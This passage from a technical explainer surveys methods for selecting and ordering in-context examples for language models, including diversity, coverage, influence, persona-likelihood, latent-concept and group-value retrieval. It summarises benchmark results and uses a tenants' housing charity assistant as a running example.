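The algorithm picks C, although B is much closer to the query. It would pick B only if λ were above about 0.81, so the result depends on a weight the developer must set.

A determinantal point process scores a whole set at once. It starts from a table L with an entry for every pair of examples, L_ij = r_i · r_j · sim(i, j), where r_i is the relevance of example i to the query. The probability of choosing a set is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to it. For two examples, the determinant is

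r_i² · r_j² · (1 − sim(i, j)²)

A pair's score is close to zero when its two examples are near-duplicates, however relevant they are. With the same numbers as before, A and B score 0.90² × 0.88² × 0.0975, or about 0.06, and A and C score 0.38, so the pair with C is about six times as likely to be chosen. Schoch and Ji describe a version in which the table is learned, so that it reflects both relevance and variety.

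Coverage methods ask whether the set as a whole deals with every part of the query. A typical score is

coverage(S) = sum, over the parts of the query, of the best match that any example in S offers for that part

A tenant might write, "My landlord wants to come in while I'm away to fix the boiler." A similarity search could return four examples about boilers. A coverage score instead measures how well the examples together cover the parts of the message, which can be words, grammatical structures or steps of reasoning. Once one example covers the boiler, another boiler example adds nothing to the score, but an example about a landlord's right of entry adds a lot.

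There is no general answer to how varied the examples in a prompt should be. Schoch and Ji reviewed experiments that compared similar examples, diverse examples and an even mixture of the two, and none of the three was best on every dataset.

### Influence and conditional entropy

Influence methods estimate what an example contributes by trying it out in many prompts. In its simplest form, the score is

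influence(e) = average accuracy of prompts with e − average accuracy of prompts without e

The other examples in each prompt vary at random, so their effects should average out. Because the calculation uses a fixed set of test questions, each example gets a single score rather than one for each query. This suits a system prompt whose examples never change, but it requires running the model a great many times.

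The last scoring rule uses the model's surprise at the query. An example gets a better score the more predictable it makes the query's own words:

H(q | e) = −Σ log p(q_t | e, q_1 … q_(t−1))

The sum, a conditional entropy, runs over the tokens q_t of the query, and the algorithm picks the examples that minimize it. The idea is that an example which makes the query easier to predict also helps the model understand it. Unlike EPR's training score, this score doesn't require a correct answer, so it works on new queries, but the model has to run once for every candidate.

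Rubin and colleagues tested an early, related method as one of their baselines. It drew 200 examples at random and kept those that made the query most probable. On the digital-assistant requests it reached 18.1%, far below BM25, presumably because 200 draws from a pool of 16,000 rarely include a close match. Newer versions use similarity search to get a shortlist, then rerank it by entropy.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, compared entropy reranking, BM25 and embeddings for choosing examples from a pool of problems of a different kind than the query. No method was consistently best. With school mathematics problems as examples, entropy reranking raised the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3's score on one logic test by 11.7 points over a prompt with no examples, more than the other two methods did. On another logic test it lowered the score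 by 3.2 points, while BM25 raised it by 2.7. The 4-billion-parameter version lost 27.6 points on one test with examples picked by BM25, but only 2.4 with examples picked by embedding. Because the baseline prompts had no examples, these results can't show whether a random pick from the same pool would have done as well.

### Does careful selection pay?

Wang and Jia (2026), in *Meta-Sel*, compared twelve methods on intent classification, the task of sorting a user's message by what the user wants. They used four datasets with 54 to 150 intents, five models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, and five examples per prompt. Their own method, Meta-Sel, estimates the probability that a candidate has the same label as the query:

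p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁ · similarity + w₂ · length ratio + b)))

The similarity here is a weighted count of shared words, and the length ratio is the candidate's length relative to the query's. The weights come from pairs of labeled training messages.

Averaged over all models and datasets, accuracy was 57% with random examples, 60% with a diversity method and 83% with Meta-Sel. But results varied widely between models, as those for the largest model and the much older Llama 2 show.

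| Dataset | Intents | GPT-OSS-20B, random | GPT-OSS-20B, Meta-Sel | Llama 2 7B, random | Llama 2 7B, Meta-Sel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 77 | 83.9% | 92.3% | 2.1% | 81.1% |
| HWU64 | 64 | 84.1% | 90.9% | 1.6% | 73.0% |
| LIU54 | 54 | 71.1% | 87.7% | 9.2% | 74.1% |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 91.6% | 84.6% | 8.0% | 48.4% |

Most of this gain comes from plain similarity. The learned weight on length was close to zero on every dataset, and in a separate test on Banking77, ranking by similarity alone scored 91.9%, compared with 92.3% for the full method. The "influence" method in the comparison also relied on similarity to weight the labels of nearby examples, so its good results are weak evidence for influence as defined above.

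Random examples performed best on CLINC150 with the strongest model. Wang and Jia suggest this is because the dataset has many intents with nearly the same wording, such as setting a reminder and setting a timer. Five examples that resemble the query but belong to the wrong intent could mislead a model that would otherwise have answered correctly. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the earlier finding that wrong labels do more harm when they all agree.

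The gains were much smaller in Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Easier to Judge than to Find*, which tests five classification tasks with two to six labels. Its method, DiSP, draws random sets of examples and predicts whether each will work, instead of searching for the best set. The researchers ran the target model on each training question with many random sets and recorded which ones led to the right answer. They used these records to train one small model to predict how hard a question is, and others to predict whether a given set would succeed on it. For a new question, DiSP draws random sets until one is predicted to succeed or it reaches a fixed number of tries.

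Trying several random sets works because good sets are often common. If a fraction ρ of random sets would lead to the right answer, the chance that K draws include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − ρ)^K. With ρ = 0.2 and ten draws, the chance is 89%.

| Model | No examples | Random | BM25 | DiSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66.4% | 73.3% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.8% | 77.8% | 80.5% | 82.9% |

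For both models, having examples helped more than choosing them well. On Llama, two selectors scored 72.1% and 71.5%, worse than random choice, although they took an average of 1.9 and 2.6 hours to train, compared with about seven minutes for DiSP.

Wang and colleagues also tried 1,000 random sets of examples on each test question to measure how many questions depend on the choice of set. The choice made little difference for the easiest questions, where almost any set worked, or for the hardest, where almost none did. For Llama, the questions in between made up 28% of a test on classifying questions by type, but only 0.7% of a test on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. A selector choosing among sets like these therefore can't gain much on the film review test.

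The two studies also differ in how many of the labels appear in each prompt. In the DiSP experiments, every random set had one example of each label. In the Meta-Sel comparison, five random examples drawn from 77 equally common intents would include the right intent in only about 6% of prompts. Much of Meta-Sel's advantage may therefore come from showing the model the right label, which its scoring rule is designed to do.

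Longer prompts should narrow the gap for the same reason, and a prompt that holds the entire pool leaves nothing to select. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) tested prompts of different lengths on posts and search results that advertise illegal goods and services. When a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model only had to separate illicit from harmless texts, retrieval with BM25 or embeddings clearly beat random choice with eight or fewer examples, but the gap was smaller with about 32 or more. With 13 categories, retrieval kept a substantial lead even in the longer prompts. Thirty-two random examples include about 16 from each of two categories, but only two or three from each of 13.

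In another experiment, Wu and colleagues hid an exact copy of the query, with its answer, among up to 127 random examples. Three of the four models still answered almost perfectly. An exact copy is easier to use than an example that is only relevant, but the result suggests that irrelevant examples do little harm to these models as long as a good one is present. For a simple task, several hundred random examples might work nearly as well as selected ones, although every query would take more computation.

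Retrieval picks different examples for each query, so someone has to label the whole pool it searches. Wu and colleagues count a 22-fold reduction in labelled data because the Mistral model, with 200 retrieved examples per prompt, nearly matched a version fine-tuned on 4,480 labelled texts. That figure includes only the 200 examples in each prompt and leaves out the rest of the pool.

### Correct examples that lower accuracy

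The earlier experiments with corrupted pools showed that labelling errors hurt performance, so filtering out wrong examples is a sensible first step. It doesn't guarantee that the remaining examples help. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, May 2026) showed that examples with correct labels can make a model much worse.

Researchers gave models 32 examples of film-review sentiment and replaced some or all of them with edited versions. They changed the sentiment of each edited sentence, often with a negation, and updated the label to match. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", labelled positive, became the same sentence with "can't", labelled negative. Each example came with an explicit instruction to do sentiment analysis. The test sentences were unedited.

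| Model | No examples | 32 original | Half edited | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 96.6% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

With only edited examples, the two Llama models did far worse than with no examples. Larger models were mostly unaffected. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 stayed at 100%, and the largest Qwen 3.5 model tested fell only to 99.4%.

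To check whether the edited sentences had merely confused the models about the task, Qiu and colleagues replaced the original sentences with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." This lowered scores less than the edited sentences had. With all 32 replaced, Llama 3.1 8B still scored 95.1% and Llama 2 7B 85.6%.

Their explanation is a "contextual evidence shift". A model infers more from its examples than the task. It also infers what kind of input to expect and which features decide the answer. If ρ is the share of edited examples, the evidence in the prompt is a mixture,

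(1 − ρ) × original examples + ρ × edited examples

and as ρ grows, the model may come to expect that sentences mean the reverse of what their wording suggests. It then applies this expectation to a plain sentence that contains no reversal. In the terms of the Bayesian account, the examples fit two concepts, "judge the sentiment" and "judge the sentiment of sentences with a twist", and edited examples favour the second.

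If this explanation is right, the edited examples should help with edited test sentences. They did for Llama 2 7B, whose accuracy rose from 48.0% with the original examples to 88.7% with the edited ones. The original examples had lowered its accuracy, which was 93.6% on the same sentences without any examples. But the explanation doesn't fit every model. When the examples matched the test sentences, accuracy fell from 46.1% to 28.8% for the smallest Gemma 4 model and from 39.2% to 15.8% for the smallest Qwen 3.5 model. Qiu and colleagues present the evidence shift as an abstraction, not a full account of the mechanism.

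The effect also appeared in reasoning tasks, where the edits added irrelevant facts or numbers but left the worked solution unchanged. On hard logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 57.8% to 51.9%, and on complex arithmetic problems, Llama 2 7B dropped from 50.5% to 28.2%. The largest recent models changed by less than two percentage points on the logic puzzles.

Filtering the pool by correctness alone would therefore have kept every harmful example in these experiments. Similarity search wouldn't have removed them either, because the edited film reviews were so close to the originals that BM25's top eight choices overlapped by 93% between the two pools. It is safer to filter by what Qiu and colleagues call an example's utility, which is the error rate without the example minus the error rate with it, measured on queries like those the model will get. Utility is a form of influence, and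 it can be positive for one kind of query and negative for another. Measuring it means collecting some real queries before building the pool. If a charity took all its example questions from disputes that reached its lawyers, it could have 500 correct answers and still have a poor pool for tenants who only want to know what a word means.

### When the target is a manner of behaving

Nearly all of these experiments measure task accuracy. EPR needs a correct output for each training input, and DiSP learns from right and wrong answers. The charity could mark its assistant's replies as right or wrong about the law, but a curt reply and a kind one can both be right. Training a selector on those marks would not make it favor either tone.

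Similarity search can make an assistant's tone vary by topic, because it selects examples by comparing questions, not how the answers are written. Suppose one employee wrote all the pool's answers about repairs in blunt sentences, and another wrote the answers about deposits more sympathetically. An assistant that retrieves the nearest examples for each query would be blunt with tenants whose boilers had broken and kind to those who wanted their deposits back, even if all its answers were accurate. A fixed set of examples would keep the tone steadier but lose the benefit of examples close to the query.

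Accuracy scores also don't measure side effects. Two sets of examples could produce equally accurate answers while only one leads the assistant to keep every reply under 40 words or refer people to a lawyer unnecessarily. To detect such effects, the charity would have to score replies for these features separately, including replies to questions unlike those in the examples.

Some of the methods would still work with such a score. Influence needs only a number for each reply, so ratings of warmth or bluntness could replace accuracy. EPR is harder to adapt, since the probability of a model reply depends on its facts and wording as well as its tone. An example could score well because it makes the right legal terms likely, without improving the tone. Other methods start from the behaviour itself and select examples for the latent concept or persona that the examples suggest.

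## Choosing examples to bring out a persona, a style or a group's values

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes a prompt that made a base model act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Two Anthropic researchers wrote its 14 conversations, about 4,600 words in total, ad hoc, without a selection algorithm and before the team had built any tests to measure the result.

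The assistant never refuses a dangerous request or resists manipulation in any of the conversations. The prompt still improved the larger models' scores on about 50 harmlessness tests, in which a model had to prefer the better of two replies. It also made the models' text less toxic, and the reduction after toxic openings grew with model size. In terms of latent concepts, the conversations are evidence that the assistant is a considerate character, and such a character probably doesn't help people build bombs in most of a base model's training text.

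The inferred character can also have unwanted traits. Askell and colleagues worried that a model would imitate an honest-seeming human assistant and imply, for instance, that it could book a flight.

### Style or careful choice?

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, got a similar effect from three examples. They first compared a Llama 2 chat model's replies to 1,000 queries, token by token, with what the base model would have written at the same point. The chat model's token was the base model's most likely one 77.7% of the time and among its three most likely 92.2% of the time. Most of the differences were in words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember", and in safety disclaimers. If post-training mainly changes style, a few examples in the right style might replace it.

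The URIAL method uses one fixed prompt of 671 words, made up of a general instruction followed by three questions and answers. The answers first engage with the question, then give details, in a numbered list where suitable, and end with a short summary. In one example, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests something constructive.

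OpenAI models graded the replies from 1 to 5. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

| Version | Average | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.18 | 1.97 |
| Base model, examples similar to the query | 3.72 | 2.17 |
| Base model, URIAL | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| Post-trained chat model | 4.47 | 5.00 |

URIAL's three fixed examples, written in a good style, beat examples retrieved for each query from a pool of 800,000. The comparison tests more than style, because URIAL's prompt also included an instruction to be harmless, and one of the three examples showed how. With Mistral 7B as the base model, URIAL scored 4.63, ahead of the official post-trained version at 4.44. A different set of three examples scored 4.64.

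Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that post-trained models usually scored higher than their base versions with URIAL on MT-Bench, a standard test scored out of 10. Llama 3 8B averaged 5.75 with URIAL, while its post-trained version averaged 7.86. Part of URIAL's success also came from its settings for picking each next token. With the same settings and no examples, Mistral 7B already scored 6.5 on the opening questions, compared with 7.0 with URIAL.

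They then replaced Lin and colleagues' three URIAL examples with three random ones from SkillMix, a carefully curated dataset of 4,000 questions and answers. The random examples did as well as URIAL's on Mistral and better on average on Llama 3.1 8B. Random examples from Evol-Instruct, a lower-quality dataset, did worse than URIAL's.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues took URIAL's examples apart:

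| Contents of the prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with each other's answers | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Random answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Random answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Complete, correct examples | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Answers without their questions worked almost as well as complete examples, which supports the view that examples help mainly through their style. But content matters too, since answers paired with the wrong questions did worse than no examples. By contrast, random labels did little harm in the classification tests by Min and colleagues. A random label is still a possible answer to the question, whereas a recipe given in reply to a tax question shows the model an assistant that ignores its user.

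For general helpfulness, then, the quality of the pool matters more than which three examples are drawn from it, though choosing can still help. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 SkillMix examples, one at a time, as a fourth example after URIAL's three, and the best one raised Llama 3.1 8B's MT-Bench score from 6.95 to 7.61. However, most of the candidates helped, and a fifth and sixth example together added only 0.20. The best fourth example for Mistral raised its MT-Bench score but lowered its win rate on a second test from 8.2% to 7.5%, so some of the gain was probably specific to the test used for the search.

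URIAL's examples also carried an unintended signal. Each conversation ends after one reply, and models using the examples handled follow-up questions badly. When Zhao and colleagues added a second question and answer to each example, Llama 3.1 8B's score on follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44, though Mistral's barely changed.

### Scoring examples by how much they reveal a persona

Choosing examples at random works if every example in the pool shows the desired manner. It works less well if the pool is mixed or the desired character is far from the model's default. For such cases, *PICLe* (Choi and Li, 2024) proposed ranking statements by the likelihood ratio p(statement | persona) / p(statement).

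The original model can supply the denominator, because a language model assigns a probability to any text. For the numerator, Choi and Li fine-tune a copy of the model on statements related to the persona. The score of a candidate x is

δ(x) = log p_persona(x) − log p_original(x)

where each term adds up the log probabilities of the statement's tokens. The candidates with the highest scores go into the prompt of the original model, and the copy has no further use. Fine-tuning took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

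Suppose the persona is a very thrifty person and the pool contains three statements. The log probabilities here are invented.

| Statement | Persona model | Original model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I like to save money." | −9 | −11 | 2 |
| "I wash out freezer bags and use them until they split." | −40 | −48 | 8 |
| "My cousin's tortoise won a raffle in Lisbon." | −51.5 | −52 | 0.5 |

The statement about saving money is by far the most probable under the persona model, so a rule based only on that model's probabilities would pick it. But plenty of people who aren't thrifty also say they like to save money. The statement is already likely under the original model, and fine-tuning makes it only about seven times as probable (e² ≈ 7.4). Fine-tuning makes the sentence about freezer bags nearly 3,000 times as probable, because few people except the very thrifty would say it. Being rare isn't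 enough for a statement to be chosen, either. The one about the tortoise is unlikely under both models, so the difference is small.

The statements that Choi and Li's method selected show the same pattern. For a persona interested in literature, ranking by the persona model's probability alone produced "Reading is an important part of my life" and two similar lines. The ratio favoured longer, more specific statements, such as one about discussing what poems mean and how writers' lives shaped their work. Longer statements probably have an advantage because they have more tokens over which a difference can build up. This does no harm with yes-or-no answers, but if the examples were full replies, the same rule could teach an assistant to be long-winded.

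Choi and Li tested 99 personas. For each one, the data contained 500 statements that the persona would agree with and 500 that it would reject, and the model had to answer whether it would say each one. The prompt had three examples with their correct answers. The figures are the percentage of new statements on which the model answered as the persona would:

| Selection | Llama 2 7B chat | Vicuna 7B | GPT-J 6B |
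|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 65.5% | 50.1% | no usable answers |
| Random | 79.7% | 72.8% | 58.4% |
| Diversity | 78.2% | 69.1% | 56.0% |
| Similarity | 84.6% | 71.5% | 55.9% |
| PICLe | 88.1% | 78.6% | 67.0% |

PICLe was best on all three models, while choosing examples by similarity did worse than choosing them at random on two of them. Both halves of the score were necessary. On Llama 2, choosing by the persona model's probability alone gave 72.1%, and choosing by the original model's alone gave 71.8%. Examples worked better than instructions. Telling Llama 2 to adopt the named persona lowered its result to 53.9%, and adding a one-sentence description written by the model raised it to 74.9%.

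However, filtering the pool of examples helped more than the scoring rule did. In the main test, the pool mixed statements the persona would accept with ones it would reject. When Choi and Li removed the rejected statements, random choice rose from 79.7% to 91.5%, above PICLe's result with the mixed pool. PICLe also improved, to 93.1%, but its lead over similarity shrank to 0.7 points. Removing those statements would have taken no extra work, because the examples in the prompt already needed correct answers. Someone with a mixed pool should therefore filter it this way before trying anything more complicated.

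Using more examples also reduces the benefit of careful selection. With ten examples from the mixed pool, PICLe scored 92.3% and random choice 87.9%, a gap about half as large as with three examples. Bigelow and colleagues have since brought out personas in newer models with randomly drawn examples of the same kind of question, so careful selection mainly reduces the number of examples needed.

Choi and Li left open-ended replies to future research, so it is less clear how well the method works for them. *IROTE* (2025), a newer method for bringing out human-like traits, includes PICLe among its baselines. The available questionnaires contained mainly statements that fit each trait, so *IROTE* used GPT-4o to write 500 statements per trait to train the persona model. A persona model trained this way learns the trait as GPT-4o portrays it, including any stereotypes and habits of phrasing.

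### Learning the target from data

PICLe scores an example by how much more probable it is under the persona than under the original model, while latent-concept selection scores it by how probable the concept is given the example. For an ideal Bayesian model, the two scores would rank examples in the same order, but they lead to different procedures.

In *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, Wang and colleagues added ten new tokens per task to the vocabulary of GPT-2 Large, a small model. These concept tokens have no meaning at first. Training changes only their vectors, leaving the rest of the model alone, until putting them before an input makes the correct label as probable as possible. (For tasks such as sentiment, the researchers trained in the other direction, so that the tokens and the label predict the text.) The concept tokens then represent the task, and Wang and colleagues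 use them in reverse. They place the tokens after each candidate example and compute

score(x, y) = p(concept tokens | x, y)

relative to the same figure for the concept tokens of other tasks. An example gets a high score if it points clearly to this task. The four best examples out of 100 form a fixed prompt for every query.

Choosing examples this way raised accuracy by 12.5% relative to random examples across eight classification datasets and eight early GPT models. The gain disappeared when randomly chosen ordinary words replaced the concept tokens. The highest-scoring film reviews were longer and more complex, and some contained a "but", which again suggests that informative examples are rarely the blandest.

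A small model can also choose examples for a larger one. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.5% with random examples, 78.1% with similar ones and 81.2% with examples that Llama 2 7B had selected. The test had only 200 problems, so the lead over similar examples is about six problems. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) builds on this approach by also using how a task's learned embedding changes during training.

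Wang and colleagues worked on tasks with right answers, but the same procedure could learn a tone or a policy from sample replies. Concept tokens can also encode unwanted patterns if those patterns help predict the data. *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables* (Bhaila, Van and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this using American census records from 1994. The task was to predict from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000. In the training data, 31% of the men and 11% of the women did.

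Their method, FairICL, leaves the pool of real records unchanged and alters the concept used to rank them. It creates synthetic people in steps:

1. Pick an income label at random.
2. Fill in attributes such as occupation and education one at a time, using values found in real records that match the label and the attributes chosen so far.
3. Pick the person's sex at random, regardless of everything else.
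4. Choose a relationship and marital status that fit the sex, since words such as "husband" would reveal it.

Bhaila and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to choose examples both for that model and for the 13-billion-parameter version. They trained concept tokens on real records together with synthetic ones in which education still predicts income but sex doesn't, then used the tokens to score only the real records. They measured the gap between men and women in how often the model predicted a high income, both overall and among people who really had one.

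| Answering model | Selection | Accuracy | Gap, everyone | Gap, high earners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Random | 69.9% | 8 points | 8 points |
| Llama 2 7B | Latent concept | 70.0% | 17 points | 17 points |
| Llama 2 7B | FairICL | 68.5% | 2 points | 1 point |
| Llama 2 13B | Random | 76.0% | 14 points | 11 points |
| Llama 2 13B | Latent concept | 77.5% | 16 points | 12 points |
| Llama 2 13B | FairICL | 75.7% | 8 points | 3 points |

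On the smaller model, ordinary latent-concept selection doubled the gap and barely improved accuracy. FairICL nearly closed the gap but lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. An explicit instruction to be fair did not help the larger model. Its gap across all people was 20 points even with a balanced set of examples, although this result varied a lot between runs. When the researchers filled in every attribute of the synthetic people at random, the smaller model's gap was 1 point, but accuracy dropped to 58.6% because randomizing the attributes also removed the useful patterns.

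These results come from one dataset and two older models, but the same problem could easily arise with tone of voice. The housing charity's answers are blunt about repairs and sympathetic about deposits, so a concept learned from them would tie each tone to its topic. Rewriting some answers in the other tone before training would break that link, much as the synthetic people did.

### When groups weigh values differently

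A persona has one set of opinions, but members of a group disagree with each other and care about some questions more than others. In *SPICA*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that choosing examples by similarity ignores these differences. Two groups may both want an assistant to be accurate and respectful but rank these values differently. If a user asks whether to believe in God, a similarity search may retrieve, for every group, an example about the pros and cons of religion. For a group that feels strongly that an assistant shouldn't give personal advice, an example about whether to lie to a friend might show that norm better.

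SPICA starts from a scenario bank. Each scenario has a user's question and five kinds of response: a polite refusal, brief facts, detailed facts, several perspectives, or the assistant's own opinion. Members of each group rate how appropriate each response is, from 1 to 5, and the bank keeps every individual rating. From these ratings, SPICA computes two measures for each group:

stability = −(variance between members' ratings of the same response), averaged over responses

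contrast = variance between one member's ratings of different responses, averaged over members

Stability is high when members agree with each other, and contrast is high when they care which response the assistant gives. An invented example with two members and two responses shows why both are needed. Each cell gives a member's rating of a refusal, then of an opinion.

| Scenario | Member 1 | Member 2 | Stability | Contrast |
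|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1 | 5, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | −4 | 4 |

In scenario A, both members clearly want a refusal. In B they agree only because neither has a preference, and in C they have strong preferences that conflict. Only A shows a norm of the group. SPICA combines the two measures with the distance between the new question and the scenario's question:

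combined distance = w_d · distance + w_s · stability + w_c · contrast + c

and retrieves scenarios with the lowest values. A linear regression sets the weights separately for each group, so that the combined distance predicts how far the group's ratings of a retrieved scenario will be from its ratings of responses to the new question.

Chen and colleagues divided Americans into four groups by party (Republican or Democrat) and by whether they regularly took part in religious activities. They built and tuned SPICA using ratings from 544 people, who judged responses to questions from an existing collection of contentious conversations. For GPT-4o, the error in matching a group's ratings fell from 1.60 when retrieval used similarity alone to 1.42 with SPICA. This is weak evidence of better retrieval, because the researchers measured the error on the same questions they had used to set SPICA's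 weights. They also guaranteed only two raters per group for each scenario, which makes any estimate of agreement within a group very noisy.

The final evaluation used 75 new questions and 120 new raters. About a third of the raters judged a version for the whole population, leaving an average of 20 or fewer per group. For each group, the raters compared GPT-4o's replies with its replies without examples. The table gives the difference on the five-point scale:

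| Group | Similarity | SPICA |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |
| All groups | +0.02 | +0.07 |

SPICA's advantage over similarity averaged 0.05 points across all groups and was not statistically significant. Both Republican groups gained 0.16 points, with p-values of 0.044 for the non-religious group and 0.051 for the religious one. With four groups, a p-value of 0.044 could easily arise by chance. Chen and colleagues emphasise that SPICA helped every group, whereas similarity made replies worse for Republicans. Helping every group would be valuable if the result held up in a larger study, but non-religious Democrats did better with similarity. With Llama 3 8B, no version improved much on the model without examples.

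The evaluation also changed both the retrieval method and the responses shown with each question. The similarity prompt showed only the highest-rated response to each retrieved question, while the best SPICA prompt showed a good and a bad one. Some of the gain may therefore come from including bad responses rather than from better retrieval.

### Showing bad examples next to good ones

A bad example can help a model identify which feature of the good ones matters. IBM's *Few-shot steering of model behavior*, a guide to the company's steering toolkit, uses pools of positive and negative examples to teach a model to be concise. When the question is about the capital of France, the positive answer is "Paris" and the negative one is "The capital of France is Paris." Both answers give the same fact, so the relevant difference must be the length or the use of a full sentence.

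In IBM's demonstration, Llama 3.1 8B first answered a question about pints with "There are 16 fluid ounces in a pint." When given eight positive and eight negative examples, it answered "16". It gave the same answer when the toolkit drew 12 random examples from each pool. But the demonstration covers only one question, and IBM didn't try the positive examples alone, which might have been enough.

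Chen and colleagues made that comparison by having 240 people rate replies produced with four kinds of prompt. The prompts showed either the best response alone or both the best and the worst, and gave either the text of a response or an instruction describing it. The figures are again differences from replies without examples.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Good response | −0.04 | −0.06 |
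| Good and bad responses | +0.10 | −0.04 |
| Good instruction | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Good and bad instructions | −0.01 | −0.01 |

For GPT-4o, adding a bad response turned a slight loss into the largest gain and the only significant one. Adding a bad instruction had the opposite effect. This may be because a description such as "politely refuse" already identifies the relevant feature, so a bad instruction adds little except another behaviour to imitate. The researchers didn't check whether the replies copied anything from the bad examples, so the ratings can't confirm this.

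The most relevant measurements of copying use examples that the prompt presents as good. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave four models classification examples only from categories that were wrong for the query. Examples that closely resembled the query hurt performance more than random ones, because the models tended to follow the labels of similar examples. The researchers also rewrote the answers in summarisation and story-writing examples in a different style, without telling the models to adopt it. When the example answers were worded formally, GPT-3.5's score for overlap with human summaries of chat messages fell from 32.3 to 27.6, close to the 26.4 it got without examples.

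A heading such as "Inappropriate response" should reduce this kind of imitation, but a model may still copy the bad example beneath it. If models copy labelled examples more when they resemble the query, the riskiest bad examples are those most like the query, which similarity search would also retrieve.

In the prompt for the tenants' assistant, the example that explains "sublet" without a referral could be paired with a bad answer that gives the same explanation but adds a referral. To find out whether the bad answer does more harm than good, the charity could ask the assistant a set of simple questions with and without that answer in the prompt, and count the unnecessary referrals. It should also ask some questions about disputes, in case the assistant has learned to avoid referrals altogether.

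## What the balance and order of examples signal

A set of examples shows how often each answer occurs and in what order, as well as what a good answer looks like. Suppose the housing charity also wants a model to sort messages into urgent and routine, and three of its four examples are urgent. Even if every label is correct, the model may treat most messages as urgent.

In the Bayesian account, this is a reasonable inference about the base rate, the share of all cases that have a given label. If the model starts by treating every possible share as equally likely, then after three urgent messages out of four it should put the chance that the next one is urgent at (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or two in three. Suppose a new message has wording that is 1.5 times as common in routine messages as in urgent ones. Its chance of being urgent is 40% with even prior odds and 57% with prior odds of 2 to 1 in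 favor of urgent, so the balance of the examples changes the more likely label from routine to urgent.

This inference is sound only if the examples are a random sample of the charity's messages. If an employee picked them to illustrate tricky cases, their ratio doesn't show how common each kind of message is.

### Early evidence from GPT-2 and GPT-3

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 favoured labels that were common in its examples (majority-label bias) or appeared near the end (recency bias). The two biases can conflict. When three positive film reviews came before one negative review, the 2.7-billion-parameter version labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although only half were negative. If it had inferred base rates from the examples, it would have leaned towards positive.

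Changing the order of four examples could move GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. With two example reviews in the prompt, its accuracy was 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when the positive one did. GPT-3 also copied answers from the examples when completing facts, such as where someone was born. It gave one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although one of them was correct in only 24.7% of cases.

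Zhang, Feng and Tan (2022), in *Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning*, tested whether a good order could make any set of examples work well. They drew 30 sets of four examples for a task with six types of question, and looked for the best of the 24 possible orders of each set. With the 345-million-parameter GPT-2, 9 of the 30 sets gave lower accuracy even in their best order than random examples gave on average. Schoch and Ji describe these sets as falling below a random baseline, which here means the average accuracy of prompts with random examples rather than the accuracy of random guessing.

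### How much order matters in newer models

Order has a smaller effect in most recent measurements. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, as well as GPT-5 nano. For each task, they combined ten sets of examples with ten orders. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 1.97 percentage points when the order changed and 2.25 when the examples changed. The researchers conclude that order deserves as much attention as selection, but neither mattered very much, since a standard deviation of 2 points means a gap of roughly 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. GPT-5 nano was slightly more sensitive to order than to the choice of examples.

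*OptiSeq* (2025) reports larger effects. With three examples, accuracy varied by about 17 points across orders for classification and 12 points for generating sequences of software calls. One likely reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues used 8 to 28 examples per prompt, so the last example carried less weight. Another is that their classification prompts had two examples for each label, so no label was in the majority.

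A developer can look for a good order by testing many orders on labelled questions. Li and colleagues tested 128 random orders this way, and the best one achieved about 99% of the highest possible accuracy on new classification questions. But an order that worked well on one mathematics dataset did no better than average on another. In *OptiSeq*, the best order also differed between models and between queries.

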